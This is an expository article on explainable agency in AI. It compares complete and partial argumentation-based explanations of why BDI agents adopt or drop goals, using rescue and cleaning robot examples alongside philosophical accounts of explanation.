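# Complete and Partial Explanations of an Agent's Goals and Decisions

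## Agents, goals and the questions people ask about them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that holds information, has goals and chooses actions to achieve them. People who rely on an agent may ask it why it took an action or adopted a goal. A complete explanation includes all the information relevant to the decision by a stated standard, and a partial explanation includes only some of that same information. The standard needs to be stated because researchers have proposed several, and an explanation that meets one can fall well short of another.

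*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) mentions a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal for another one and must then explain why to its commander. Suppose the robot was surveying a bridge and left halfway through to look for a patrol. A short true answer would be that the patrol had stopped answering its radio. A longer true answer would give more of the robot's reasons. The patrol had missed two radio calls. Radios often fail in that valley, which counted against going, but engineers had installed a relay there that morning, so a radio fault was less likely than usual. No other vehicle was within an hour's drive. Leaving the survey unfinished would delay a convoy until the next day, but the robot's standing instructions rank people in danger above convoys.

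Everything in the short answer is true, and it may be the better answer over a bad radio link. But a commander who knows about the valley and not the relay will think the robot made a mistake. She also can't tell from the short answer whether the robot took the convoy into account.

Langley and colleagues named the ability to answer such questions "explainable agency", and argued that people would not trust autonomous agents without it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) traces the demand for it back to the era of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, and attributes the demand's recent revival to governments, above all to the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law. Some early expert systems simply replayed their chains of inference. Langley and colleagues wanted something harder, an agent that receives instructions, works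 for a long time with little or no supervision, and then accounts for everything it did. *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, a later book, distinguishes this from interpretable machine learning, which typically gives specialists some insight into a learned model. Explainable agency also serves non-specialists, and the book says the best way to evaluate it is through studies with human subjects.

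### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent can report its reasons only if something inside it serves as a reason. Much of the research on explaining goals therefore uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programmers give them an explicit store for each of the three. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a design in which beliefs are whatever component represents the likely state of the world and changes after each act of sensing. This component can be a variable or a database, and its contents may be wrong. Desires are the agent's information about its objectives and their priorities. An agent may have many desires at once, and they may conflict.

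Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent needs intentions, even if its beliefs and desires seem to settle what to do, because the world can change while the agent is deciding or acting. An agent that follows decision theory recalculates the best course whenever the world changes, but the world may change again during the calculation. An ordinary computer program has the opposite fault of running to the end whatever happens. To avoid both faults, an agent has to store the course it has chosen as its intention, keep to it by default, and reconsider it only now and then.

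The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which feed into later reasoning. *Two Faces of Intention* also points out that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. If two routes were equally good and the agent settled on the northern one last night, an explanation of why it drove north has to include that decision, because no list of its beliefs about the roads and its desires about arriving would be enough.

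A commitment is a goal that an agent has settled on pursuing, not merely one it has reason to want. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify an agent's commitment to its goals by stating when it can drop them. Rao and Georgeff also classify agents by when they drop their commitments. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, while an open-minded agent also drops them in response to changes in its desires.

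Their working example was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents computed the best landing order and then committed to it single-mindedly. It kept the order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. It did not reconsider merely because a shift in the wind had made another order better. So if a controller had asked at seven o'clock why the aircraft were landing in this order, the answer might have been that the order was best at twenty to seven and was still feasible. The robot at the bridge must be of the open-minded kind, because it left a survey it could still have completed when it acquired a more urgent objective.

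### What a question can be about

"Why did you do that?" can refer to adopting a goal, choosing a plan for it, or carrying out a single action. In *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020) make a similar distinction between deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it. The two often happen at different times. In an example from *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), someone decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use.

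The same paper describes a robot called Rosie, who repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a video display, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one. She then finds that somebody has turned the contrast off, so she drops her intention to replace the tube and turns the contrast up. As with the robot at the bridge, one intention gives way to another, but Rosie's goal never changes. An explanation of why she adopted that goal would be the same before and after, and would not help somebody who wants to know why she did not replace the tube.

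A single action can also be explained by either a belief or a desire. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window. One can say that he believed someone was outside, or that he wanted to see who was there. People who hear only one of these explanations generally infer the other without noticing.

The form of a question affects the answer as much as its object does. The answer to a plain "why?" is whatever led to the decision, with no limit on how far back to go. The answer to "Why X rather than F?" needs only the reasons that separate X from F, where F is the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. The same action therefore needs different answers for different foils. If the commander asks why the robot went to look for the patrol rather than finish the survey, the answer is that people rank above convoys. If she asks why it went itself rather than leave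 the search to another vehicle, the answer is that no other vehicle was within an hour.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) distinguishes contrastive questions from counterfactual ones. A contrastive question is about something the agent did, compared with a possible alternative, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something it did not do, such as what the robot would have done without the relay.

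"Why not F?" is hard to answer because an agent can pass over an option for several reasons. It may never have thought of the option, may have weighed it and found it worse, or may have thought of it and rejected it without weighing it. The design of Bratman and colleagues deliberately does the last of these most of the time. To save the agent from thinking about everything, a filter removes any option that clashes with its existing plans, unless the option meets one of a set of conditions that force a reconsideration. In another version of the story, Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind on the spot but carries on with the one she brought. She didn't use the spare because she already had a plan, and the spare wasn't surprising enough to make her reconsider it. She might naturally say "The one I brought was better", and in one variant of the story that is true, but it played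 no part in her decision.

### Logs, explanations and justifications

An agent must keep records to answer questions like these. Langley and colleagues ask for three separate things: records of the decisions made during planning and execution, summary reports in terms people can follow, and answers to questions about particular choices. Only the reports and answers are explanations. According to Sado and colleagues, a BDI agent's log typically preserves all its earlier mental states and actions, and an explanation algorithm then selects some of the beliefs and goals. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) wants the answer to include only the detail needed to convey the reasons for the decision in question.

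An answer can omit nearly all of a log and still be a complete explanation, because most of the log (wheel commands, routine radio checks) is irrelevant to any given question. The log itself can also be an incomplete explanation. If the robot's log records the final choice but none of the alternatives, nobody can tell from it why the robot did not choose the survey.

An agent with no record of how it made a decision could still produce a plausible story about it. Langley argues that an account should count as an explanation only if it gives real insight into why the agent acted. He is asking for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the decision. He infers that agents should make decisions transparently in the first place, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. That requirement would rule out a large share of the agents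 now in use.

Justifying a decision means giving what would make it right, which is different from explaining what produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most contemporary philosophers start from a similar division between normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which the person took to favour the action and which guided her. An earlier version of the entry describes Galahad, who is busy with a wholly pointless activity because of false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he is doing perfectly well but do nothing to justify it.

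A reason can also explain an action without justifying it. In *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, Letia and Groza (2013) consider a firm that misses a delivery date. "Our supplier has not sent the parts" explains the delay but may not excuse it, since the firm may never have paid for the parts. "An emergency forces us not to deliver" would excuse the delay, but gives the customer almost no information about what went wrong. In the logic Letia and Groza build around this difference, a conclusion reached from a rule and a premise is justified only if both of them are justified, and is merely explained if either of them is merely explained.

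Langley uses "justification" differently from this report. He describes a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and who says afterwards that saving a life came before traffic law. He calls it "justified agency" when a system follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. A justification in his sense is therefore a kind of explanation, one in which the norm really did figure in the decision. In the sense used here, the driver has explained his decision, but whether he was right to run the lights is a separate question, and an explanation can be complete even when the decision was terrible.

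### Arguments that attack and defend one another

The reasons considered in a decision rarely all favor the same option, and some are reasons to disregard others. For example, the relay in the valley matters to the decision to look for a patrol only because it answers the objection about the radios. Researchers represent these relations between reasons using a theory that Dung (1995) set out in very few definitions in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*.

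An argumentation framework is a pair, $AF = (AR, attacks)$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $attacks$ records which argument attacks which. The theory does not depend on the internal structure of the arguments. Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says first that A's government is blocking negotiations because it doesn't recognise I's government ($i_1$). A replies that I's government doesn't recognise A's either ($a$). Each argument shifts the blame to the other side, so the two attack each other, and neither side is winning. Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government ($i_2$). This would excuse I's government for not recognising A's, so it attacks $a$, and A has no answer to it. The three attacks are $(i_1, a)$, $(a, i_1)$ and $(i_2, a)$.

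A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members. Here $\{i_1, i_2\}$ is admissible, because $i_2$ defends $i_1$ against $a$. The set $\{a\}$ is not admissible, because $i_2$ attacks $a$ and $a$ does not attack $i_2$.

Sets that an agent can accept together are called extensions, and they come in several kinds:

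- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any further and remain admissible.
- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The name is an unlucky coincidence and has nothing to do with complete explanations.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. In a finite framework one builds it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that those defend, and so on until nothing new comes in.

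After I's last remark, all three definitions give $\{i_1, i_2\}$. Before that remark, there were two preferred extensions, $\{i_1\}$ and $\{a\}$, but the grounded extension was empty, so a cautious reasoner would have accepted neither side.

Such draws are common where agents have to act. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a survey published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, gives a medical example. Guidelines prescribe one drug, a recent trial favours another, and experts disagree about whether the trial's evidence is sufficient. The grounded extension is empty and there are three preferred extensions, two that include the guidelines' drug and one that includes its rival. A doctor still has to prescribe something. The arguments alone won't explain her choice, because they fit either drug, so she would also have to say how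 she settled on one extension.

The robot's decision is simpler. The first argument is that the patrol is silent and therefore in danger, so the robot should go. The second is that radios fail in that valley, so silence is not evidence of danger. It attacks the first argument's inference, but does not imply that the patrol is safe. The third is that the new relay has fixed the radios, and it attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third, so the robot accepts it, and the third defends the first. The second argument is rejected and belongs to no extension. It still matters to the decision, because without the relay it would have kept the robot at the bridge.

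## Complete and partial explanations of why an agent adopted a goal

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues define complete and partial explanations of why an agent adopted a goal. A complete explanation contains every argument that bore on the goal and records which arguments attacked which. A partial explanation contains only the arguments the agent accepted. For example, when the robot at the bridge decided to look for the patrol, it accepted two arguments and rejected the one about unreliable radios. A complete explanation of its new goal would include all three arguments, while a partial one would include only the two it accepted.

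A partial explanation includes the answer to an objection but omits the objection itself, so a listener may not see why the answer matters. For example, the robot's partial explanation would be that the patrol was silent and that engineers had installed a relay that morning. A listener who knows nothing about the valley can't tell why the relay is relevant.

### From desire to intention in four stages

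A plain BDI agent has desires and intentions and nothing in between, so it can explain the change from one to the other only as a single step. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues wanted more detail and took it from a four-stage model by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri, who treat desires and intentions as goals at different stages of processing. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, list the beliefs that matter at each stage:

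- **Activation.** Some belief triggers the goal, which becomes active. An active goal is a desire.
- **Evaluation.** The agent sets the goal aside if it believes that the goal is impossible, already achieved, or about to come true by itself. Otherwise the goal becomes pursuable.
- **Deliberation.** The agent considers what the goal would cost, whether it conflicts with other goals, and which of the conflicting goals is more valuable or will expire sooner. A goal that survives becomes chosen.
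- **Checking.** The agent asks whether it knows how to achieve the goal, is able to, and has the right conditions for it. If so, the goal becomes executive, and the agent can act on it.

In Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' implementation, a goal needs an accepted argument in its favour to pass each of the activation, deliberation and checking stages. It passes the evaluation stage unless there is an accepted argument against it, so it can pass that stage without any argument.

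Paglieri and Castelfranchi asked whether their stages have a fixed order, since people sometimes plan before they deliberate, and whether the stages are a sequential reconstruction of processes that run in parallel. If they are, a person who explained a decision stage by stage would make it sound more orderly than it was. This is mostly not a problem for a programmed agent, because its program does run the stages in order, but what each stage does can still overlap. In *Argumentation-based intention formation process*, an earlier formalization by Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues (2019), the agent looks up its plans during deliberation, because it detects conflicts between goals by comparing the plans for them. A goal for which the agent has no plan thus fails at deliberation, although the test for having a plan officially belongs to the checking stage.

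### What the agent has to remember

An argument in this system is a chain of rules that starts from the agent's beliefs. Some arguments conclude that something is true ("he has an open fracture, so he is severely injured"), and others conclude something about a goal ("he is severely injured, so take him to hospital"). Only arguments about what is true can attack another argument, by contradicting either its conclusion or something it relies on. All disputes in the agent's reasoning are therefore about facts, even when they determine which goal goes ahead.

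At each stage the agent builds one argumentation framework for all its goals. To explain a goal $g$, it extracts the arguments whose conclusion is about $g$, the arguments that attack those, the arguments that attack those attackers, and so on, with all the attacks among them. It then stores this part of the framework with the status that $g$ reached or failed to reach. The goal memory of $g$ is the resulting list of pairs $(STA, REASON)$, where $STA$ is a status such as "active" or a failure such as "not active", and $REASON$ is the extracted part of the framework.

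If the goal memory has $n$ entries, the definitions are

$$CE_g = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} REASON_i \qquad\qquad PE_g = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} E_i$$

where $CE_g$ is the complete explanation, $PE_g$ is the partial one, and $E_i$ is the extension that the agent selected from $REASON_i$. Both run over all the entries, so both are meant to cover the goal's whole history. They make different demands on the agent's memory:

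| Information | Partial explanation | Complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the agent accepted at each stage | included | included |
| Arguments it rejected | left out | included |
| Which arguments attacked which | left out | included |
| Which extension it selected, if there were several | included | left out |
| Why it selected that extension | left out | left out |

The fourth row makes the partial explanation more than a shortened version of the complete one. A complete explanation is a network of arguments and attacks that doesn't show which arguments the agent accepted. If the network has only one extension, a listener can work out which ones it accepted. If it has two, the network is consistent with either, so the listener also needs the goal's status or the partial explanation.

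The 2019 formalization stored less for each goal, keeping the accepted arguments but no attacks. That is enough for a partial explanation, but the agent had to go back to the full frameworks for anything further. The 2019 formalization also covered goals that move backwards or that the agent cancels. When the agent cancelled a goal, it stored a code number instead of the arguments: 1 if the reasons for the goal no longer held, 3 if the goal had stayed too long at one stage. The later definitions leave both backward moves and cancellations for future research, so an agent built on them could explain fairly well why it went to look for a patrol, but not why it dropped a survey it was already carrying out.

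### The man with the broken arm

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues apply the definitions to a robot that searches a disaster area for people who need help. It takes the severely injured to hospital and sends everybody else to a shelter. The robot finds a 32-year-old man with an open fracture of the arm, and somebody has also called for help from another zone, (2,6). The robot therefore has three possible goals: take the man to hospital, send him to the shelter, or go to zone (2,6).

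**Activation.** The robot has three rules about fractures. A fractured bone normally counts as a severe injury, a fractured arm normally does not, and an open fracture always does. The two "normally" rules contradict each other in this man's case, but his fracture is open, so the robot concludes that he is severely injured and activates the hospital goal. It rejects the argument for the shelter, which relied on his injury not being severe, so the shelter goal never becomes active. The call for help activates the goal of going to zone (2,6), and nothing opposes it.

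The paper represents the conflict between the open fracture and the arm in two different ways. In the goal memory, the argument from the open fracture attacks the argument from the arm and is not attacked in return, which suits a rule that has no exceptions. The robot then has a single preferred extension, in which the man is severely injured. But in the framework that the paper gives for the activation stage, the two arguments attack each other. That would create a second preferred extension, in which the injury is not severe and the man goes to the shelter, and the robot would need some further reason to choose between them. The 2019 version of the robot had such a reason, because two arguments supported "severely injured" and only one opposed it. So depending on which framework one reads, the robot took the man to hospital either because of a rule without exceptions or because more arguments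 supported "severely injured" than opposed it. These two explanations would lead a listener to expect different things of the robot in other cases.

**Evaluation.** The robot cannot take anyone who weighs more than 80 kilos to hospital, and normally cannot take anyone if there is no bed. The man weighs 70 kilos, so the weight rule produces no argument. The robot believes that no bed is available, but also that new beds have arrived, which normally means that one is free. This contradiction results in two preferred extensions, one in which a bed is free and the hospital goal can proceed, and another in which there is no bed and the goal is blocked. The robot selects the extension with the free bed, so the hospital goal becomes pursuable. The goal of going to zone (2,6) also becomes pursuable because nothing prevents it.

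**Deliberation.** The robot believes that taking the man to hospital is its most valuable goal, so this goal becomes chosen. The zone (2,6) goal remains pursuable because no argument supports choosing it.

**Checking.** The robot has a plan for getting the man to hospital and the conditions for the plan hold. The goal becomes executive.

The memory of the hospital goal then looks like this in plain words:

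| Status reached | Accepted arguments | Rejected arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Active | He has a fractured bone, so he is severely injured. He has an open fracture, so he is severely injured. He is severely injured, so take him to hospital. | The fracture is in his arm, so he is not severely injured. |
| Pursuable | New beds have arrived, so a bed is free. | No bed is available. No bed is available, so he cannot go to hospital. |
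| Chosen | This is the most valuable goal, so choose it. | None |
| Executive | There is a plan and its conditions hold, so carry it out. | None |

The weight limit does not appear in this memory. The robot had the rule and the man's weight, which was under the limit, but a test that a goal passes produces no argument. Even the complete explanation would therefore not tell a supervisor whether the robot had considered the man's weight. The explanation is complete in the sense that it includes every argument the agent built, but the agent can take things into account without building an argument about them.

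### The answers the robot gives

In an example from Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues, someone asks a robot why it took a man to hospital instead of sending him to the shelter. The robot's partial answer is that the man had an open fracture in his arm and was therefore severely injured, so it took him to hospital. The complete answer adds that a fracture in the arm might not have counted as severe, but an open fracture always does.

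Both answers use only the activation entry of the goal memory, although the definitions require joining all the entries. The partial answer should also include the arrival of new beds, the value of the goal and the existence of a plan. The complete answer should add to these the belief that no bed was available and the argument that the man therefore could not go to hospital. Someone who heard the robot's "complete" answer would not know that the robot had been in doubt about a bed.

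The shorter answers are defensible as replies to the question that was asked. The shelter goal failed at activation, so the activation entry contains everything that separates the hospital from the shelter. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues themselves remark that an agent may use only part of its goal memory, depending on the question. In a later summary, *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues include the stage in the question, so that one asks why the hospital goal became active. Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023), in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, then turned to contrastive explanations that compare the status of a single goal, meaning how far it has advanced.

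But the bed does matter to the question of why the robot took the man to hospital at all. If the robot had concluded that there was no bed, the hospital goal would have stayed at "active". The shelter goal would still have been inactive, because the rule for the shelter applies only to people who are not severely injured. On these rules, the man would have stayed where he was, so the dispute over the bed belongs in any answer to that question.

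Even the complete explanation, given in full, would not include why the robot decided that a bed was free. The arguments for and against a free bed attack each other, and nothing else attacks either of them. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues do give the reason when they describe the evaluation stage, where the robot avoided the other extension because it would have held the goal back. This agrees with the general rule they gave in 2019. An agent with several preferred extensions first compares how many arguments support the disputed beliefs and, if there is a tie, selects the extension that lets more goals through. Here there was one argument on each side, so the robot chose by the number of goals. In effect, it accepted that a bed was free because it could not otherwise have taken the man to hospital.

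This looks like wishful thinking, because a belief rests on a goal, whereas Paglieri and Castelfranchi postulate that a cognitive agent's goals have to rest on its beliefs. A programmer could still defend the rule, since driving an injured man to a full hospital may be better than leaving him in the rubble. The news of the beds might also have been more recent than the belief that there were none. That would be a good reason to trust the news, but this robot doesn't have that reason. A supervisor could judge this only if she knew how the robot had made the choice, which the goal memory does not store.

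*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) offers a partial remedy. Its explanation of an action includes whether the argument for that action belongs to every extension or only to one. If the rescue robot did the same, the supervisor would at least learn that the evidence allowed the opposite conclusion about the bed. To learn why the robot chose one conclusion over the other, she would also need the selection rule and the result of applying it. Storing both would take one extra field in each entry.

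### Explaining why a goal failed

The robot's answers about the shelter contain another error. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' partial explanation of why the robot did not send the man there includes the argument for sending him ("his injury is not severe, so send him to the shelter"), which the robot had rejected. Two accepted arguments in the same explanation attack that argument, so the listed arguments can't form an extension, and by the definition the rejected argument doesn't belong in a partial explanation.

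The slip is understandable, because without that argument the partial explanation doesn't mention the shelter. It includes only a fractured bone, an arm, an open fracture and a severe injury, so the listener must already know that the shelter is for people with lesser injuries. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues concede that the spoken version, which does omit the rejected argument, doesn't fully clarify why the man did not go to the shelter.

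Partial explanations are good at reporting obstacles to a goal but poor at reporting why an argument for it failed, because they include only accepted arguments. When a goal fails at activation because the agent rejected the argument for it, that argument is the only one that mentions the goal, and a partial explanation omits it. At evaluation, by contrast, if the robot had accepted that there was no bed, a partial explanation would have included the argument "no bed is available, so he cannot go to hospital", which names the obstacle directly.

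Complete and partial explanations can both fail to explain the result of deliberation. Suppose the person who called from zone (2,6) asks why the robot never came. The memory of that goal has three entries. The first contains the call for help and the argument for going. The second records that the goal became pursuable, and its framework is empty because there was no objection. The third records that the goal was not chosen, and its framework is also empty because there was no argument for choosing it. Combining the entries gives a complete explanation that contains only a reason to go.

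The actual reason is in the 2019 version of the example. The robot had 85 units of energy and needed 65 for the trip to hospital and 30 for the trip to zone (2,6), so it could make either trip but not both. It rated the importance of the hospital goal at 0.9 and that of the other goal at 0.7. A separate function compared these figures and passed a single belief to the argumentation, that the hospital goal was the most valuable. The energy figures and the ratings were not part of any argument, so they could not enter the goal memory. Other designs treat such comparisons as reasons. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, an explanation is a set of factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a "valuing", meaning a preference for one named option over another.

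### The same man with a closed fracture

We can find out what a partial explanation leaves out by changing the case slightly and asking what a listener would expect. Suppose the robot finds another man with a broken arm, but this time the fracture is not open.

The two "normally" rules now conflict, and neither has priority. A fractured bone normally counts as severe, a fractured arm normally does not, and each argument attacks the other. There are two preferred extensions, one with the hospital and one with the shelter. The selection rule from 2019 doesn't break the tie, because there is one argument on each side and each extension lets the same number of goals through. A cautious agent that used the grounded extension would accept neither conclusion about the injury and would activate neither goal. The robot's published rules therefore don't determine what it will do.

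Someone who had heard only the partial answer about the first man would expect "hospital" for the second. That answer listed three facts (a fractured bone, in the arm, open) followed by "therefore he was severely injured", so a listener would naturally take all three as reasons for the conclusion. The second man shares two of them, so he looks like a somewhat weaker case of the same kind. But the fracture being in the arm counted against the hospital. The partial answer includes that fact because the robot accepted it, and omits the only argument that used it because the robot rejected that argument, so the fact wrongly appears to support the hospital.

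With the complete answer, the listener knows that a broken arm supports both sides and that the open fracture was decisive. She can see that the outcome would be unsettled without the open fracture. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues report no experiment with listeners, so it is unknown how many people would draw this conclusion from a longer and more complicated answer.

The partial answer misleads only in cases where the rejected argument would have made a difference. It would lead to the right expectation about a man with a broken leg, because nothing in his case opposes the rule that fractures are severe. It would also be right about anybody with an open fracture.

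A still shorter answer, "He had an open fracture, which always counts as a severe injury", would have misled less because it leaves out the arm and the general rule about fractures. A listener would then have no particular expectation about a closed fracture, rather than a false one. In the version of the framework where nothing attacks the argument from the open fracture, that argument is also sufficient by itself to justify putting the man in hospital. In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) study explanations selected on such grounds, as an alternative to giving a whole extension, much of which may have played no part in the decision.

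### Choosing between goals that conflict

Deliberation was the least detailed part of the rescue robot's goal memory, and a companion paper expands that stage. *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski, 2020) describes a cleaning robot that has found dirt at position (5,5) and detected a technical defect in itself. It can clean the spot by picking the dirt up or by mopping, and it can get fixed by going to the workshop or by having the mechanic come to it. It has five goals, because the system treats picking up, mopping and being in the workshop as goals alongside cleaning and being fixed.

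The paper distinguishes three kinds of conflict between goals, which it takes from Castelfranchi and Paglieri:

- In a *terminal* conflict, the two goals cannot both be true at once. The robot cannot clean position (5,5) while it is in the workshop.
- In a *resource* conflict, the agent cannot afford both. The robot has 90 units of battery. Cleaning by picking up takes 70 and the workshop takes 30, so together they exceed the supply. Cleaning by mopping takes 60, which leaves exactly enough for the workshop.
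- In a conflict of *superfluity*, both goals are means to the same end, so pursuing both would be a waste. Mopping and picking up conflict in this way.

Two goals count as conflicting only if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other. The goal of being fixed therefore does not conflict with any other goal, because the mechanic can come to the robot whatever it is cleaning, and this uses none of the robot's battery.

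Each goal has a preference value above 0 and up to 1. In the example, mopping has a value of 0.8, cleaning and picking up have 0.75 each, and being fixed and being in the workshop have 0.6 each. The robot adds up the values in every conflict-free set of goals (there are 14, counting the empty set) and pursues the set with the highest total. That set is cleaning, mopping and being fixed, with a total of 2.15. Replacing mopping with picking up gives 2.10.

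The robot builds its explanations after making this choice. In the framework it used for choosing, each goal is a bare node with no reasoning inside it. Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, in *Generating Explanations from Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, point out that arguments without internal structure are hard to turn into explanations, since there is no chain of inference to read out. The robot therefore constructs a second set of arguments, using six rules:

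1. A goal with no conflicts becomes pursued.
2. A goal that conflicts with a less preferred goal becomes pursued.
3. A goal that conflicts with a more preferred goal does not become pursued.
4. A goal that conflicts with an equally preferred goal becomes pursued.
5. A goal in the set with the highest total becomes pursued.
6. A goal outside that set does not become pursued.

These rules can support opposite conclusions about the same goal. When they do, arguments from rules 5 and 6 take precedence, because the totals determined the actual outcome. As before, the complete explanation of a goal is the whole framework of these arguments, and the partial explanation is an extension of that framework.

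The complete and partial explanations are the same for four of the five goals. For example, cleaning was preferred to being in the workshop and was also in the best set, so both arguments support pursuing it and neither is rejected. The explanations differ only on why the robot did not pick up the dirt. The partial explanation is that picking up was less preferred than mopping and was outside the best set. The complete explanation adds a rejected argument, that picking up should have become pursued because it was preferred to being in the workshop. Omitting this argument does little harm, since hardly anyone who asks why the robot mopped would care how picking up compared with being in the workshop.

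In this system, the complete explanation adds information only when a goal does well in one comparison but loses overall, or does badly in one but wins overall. The extra information is trivial in the cleaning robot's case, but in other cases it may not be.

### A goal that beats each rival and still loses

Suppose an agent has three goals. Goal $g$ has a value of 0.9, and goals $h$ and $k$ have 0.5 each. Goal $g$ conflicts with both $h$ and $k$, which are compatible with each other. The agent can pursue $g$ alone, for a total of 0.9, or $h$ and $k$ together, for a total of 1.0, and it pursues $h$ and $k$.

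If somebody asks why the agent did not pursue $g$, rule 2 supplies two arguments for $g$, because $g$ was preferred to both $h$ and $k$. Rule 6 supplies one argument against it, because $g$ was outside the best set, and this argument defeats the other two. The partial explanation is only that $g$ did not belong to the set of goals with the highest total. Although $g$ was by far the most valuable of the three goals, many listeners would infer from this explanation that it was not very valuable, or at least less valuable than what the agent did instead.

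The complete explanation corrects this mistake and allows one useful prediction. If $k$ had not been available, the agent would have chosen between $g$ and $h$, and the listener knows that it preferred $g$. But the explanation also leaves her with a puzzle, because the agent preferred $g$ to each rival goal and still didn't pursue it. To resolve the puzzle and tell how close the decision was, she would need the sums, which neither explanation includes. For example, she couldn't work out from either explanation that if $k$ had been worth 0.3, the total for $h$ and $k$ would have been 0.8 and the agent would have pursued $g$.

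The explanations of $h$ have a worse gap because both omit $k$, without which $h$ would have lost. The partial explanation is that the agent pursued $h$ because it belonged to the best set of goals. The complete explanation adds that $h$ conflicted with $g$ and was less preferred than $g$. The agent chose between sets of goals but explains one goal at a time, and the rules produce arguments only about goals that conflict. Since $h$ and $k$ do not conflict, $k$ is missing even from the explanation that is complete by the stated definition.

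The agent's sentences have a similar mismatch. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each of the six rules, and so far they use the templates only for partial explanations. If an agent used them unchanged for complete explanations, it would falsely say that $g$ was preferable to $h$ and therefore "became pursued". Rejected arguments need different wording, such as "this would have been a reason to pursue $g$".

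Such agents could easily supply the missing numbers. *Generating Pseudo-Natural Language Explanations for Goal Selection*, by Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, describes a simulator of them that takes the goals' preference values as input. In its sample output, the agent explains that it committed to mopping one spot because this was preferable to picking something up at another and belonged to the set that maximizes utility, but it gives no figures for either. If the agent also stored the winning set with its total, and the best set containing the rejected goal, it could reply that $h$ and $k$ together were worth 1.0 and that $g$ was worth 0.9. That answer is shorter than the complete explanation, and a listener could use it to predict what the agent would do if any of the values changed.

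## When a causal explanation counts as complete

By the argumentation definitions, an explanation of a goal is complete if it contains every argument the agent built about that goal. This applies only to agents that store arguments. Philosophers of science have looked for a standard that would apply to any event, but the obvious candidate, a list of all the event's causes, is far too long to state. In *Causal Explanation* (Lewis, 1986), David Lewis describes a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, which had causes in turn, including the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. There are also intermediate steps between any cause and the crash, such as a swerve and then a skid. Lewis thinks the only question is whether such a causal history is infinite or "merely enormous".

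The causal history of the robot's decision to leave the bridge also includes the manufacture of its radio and the childhood of the engineer who installed the relay. Any usable standard of completeness has to leave out nearly all of this history.

### Whether a partial explanation is defective

Carl Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument from general laws and particular facts to a sentence describing what happened. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (Hempel, 1965), an explanation is "deductively complete" if its premises logically imply that sentence. Incompleteness is sometimes harmless. For example, "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" omits a law about butter and heat that everybody can supply.

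A partial explanation has a more serious gap, as in Hempel's example of a slip of Freud's pen. Freud had returned from holiday in September to find few patients and a letter from one who would arrive on 20 October. In his notes, he wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct September date. He explained the slip as expressing a wish that she were already there. Hempel grants the law this explanation needs, that people with a strong wish make slips that express it. But the premises then imply only that Freud would make some slip expressing the wish, not that he would write this date. Hempel objects that partial explanations are presented as explaining more than they do. The robot at the bridge could make the same mistake by explaining its decision with "My instructions rank people above convoys." This implies that it would leave the survey for somebody in danger, but not that it would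 go looking for this patrol.

Whether an explanation is complete by Hempel's standard depends on exactly which sentence one wants explained. Suppose somebody heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time. The heat alone completely explains why the rod got longer, since heated copper always lengthens, but not why it lengthened by a particular amount, which also depends on the stretching. In *Degree of explanation*, Northcott (2012) uses "partial" for cases like this, where the causes given explain some but not all of an effect. For Hempel, a whole event, as opposed to one fact about it, has no complete explanation because it has infinitely many aspects. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, for example, includes the temperature of the lava at every point.

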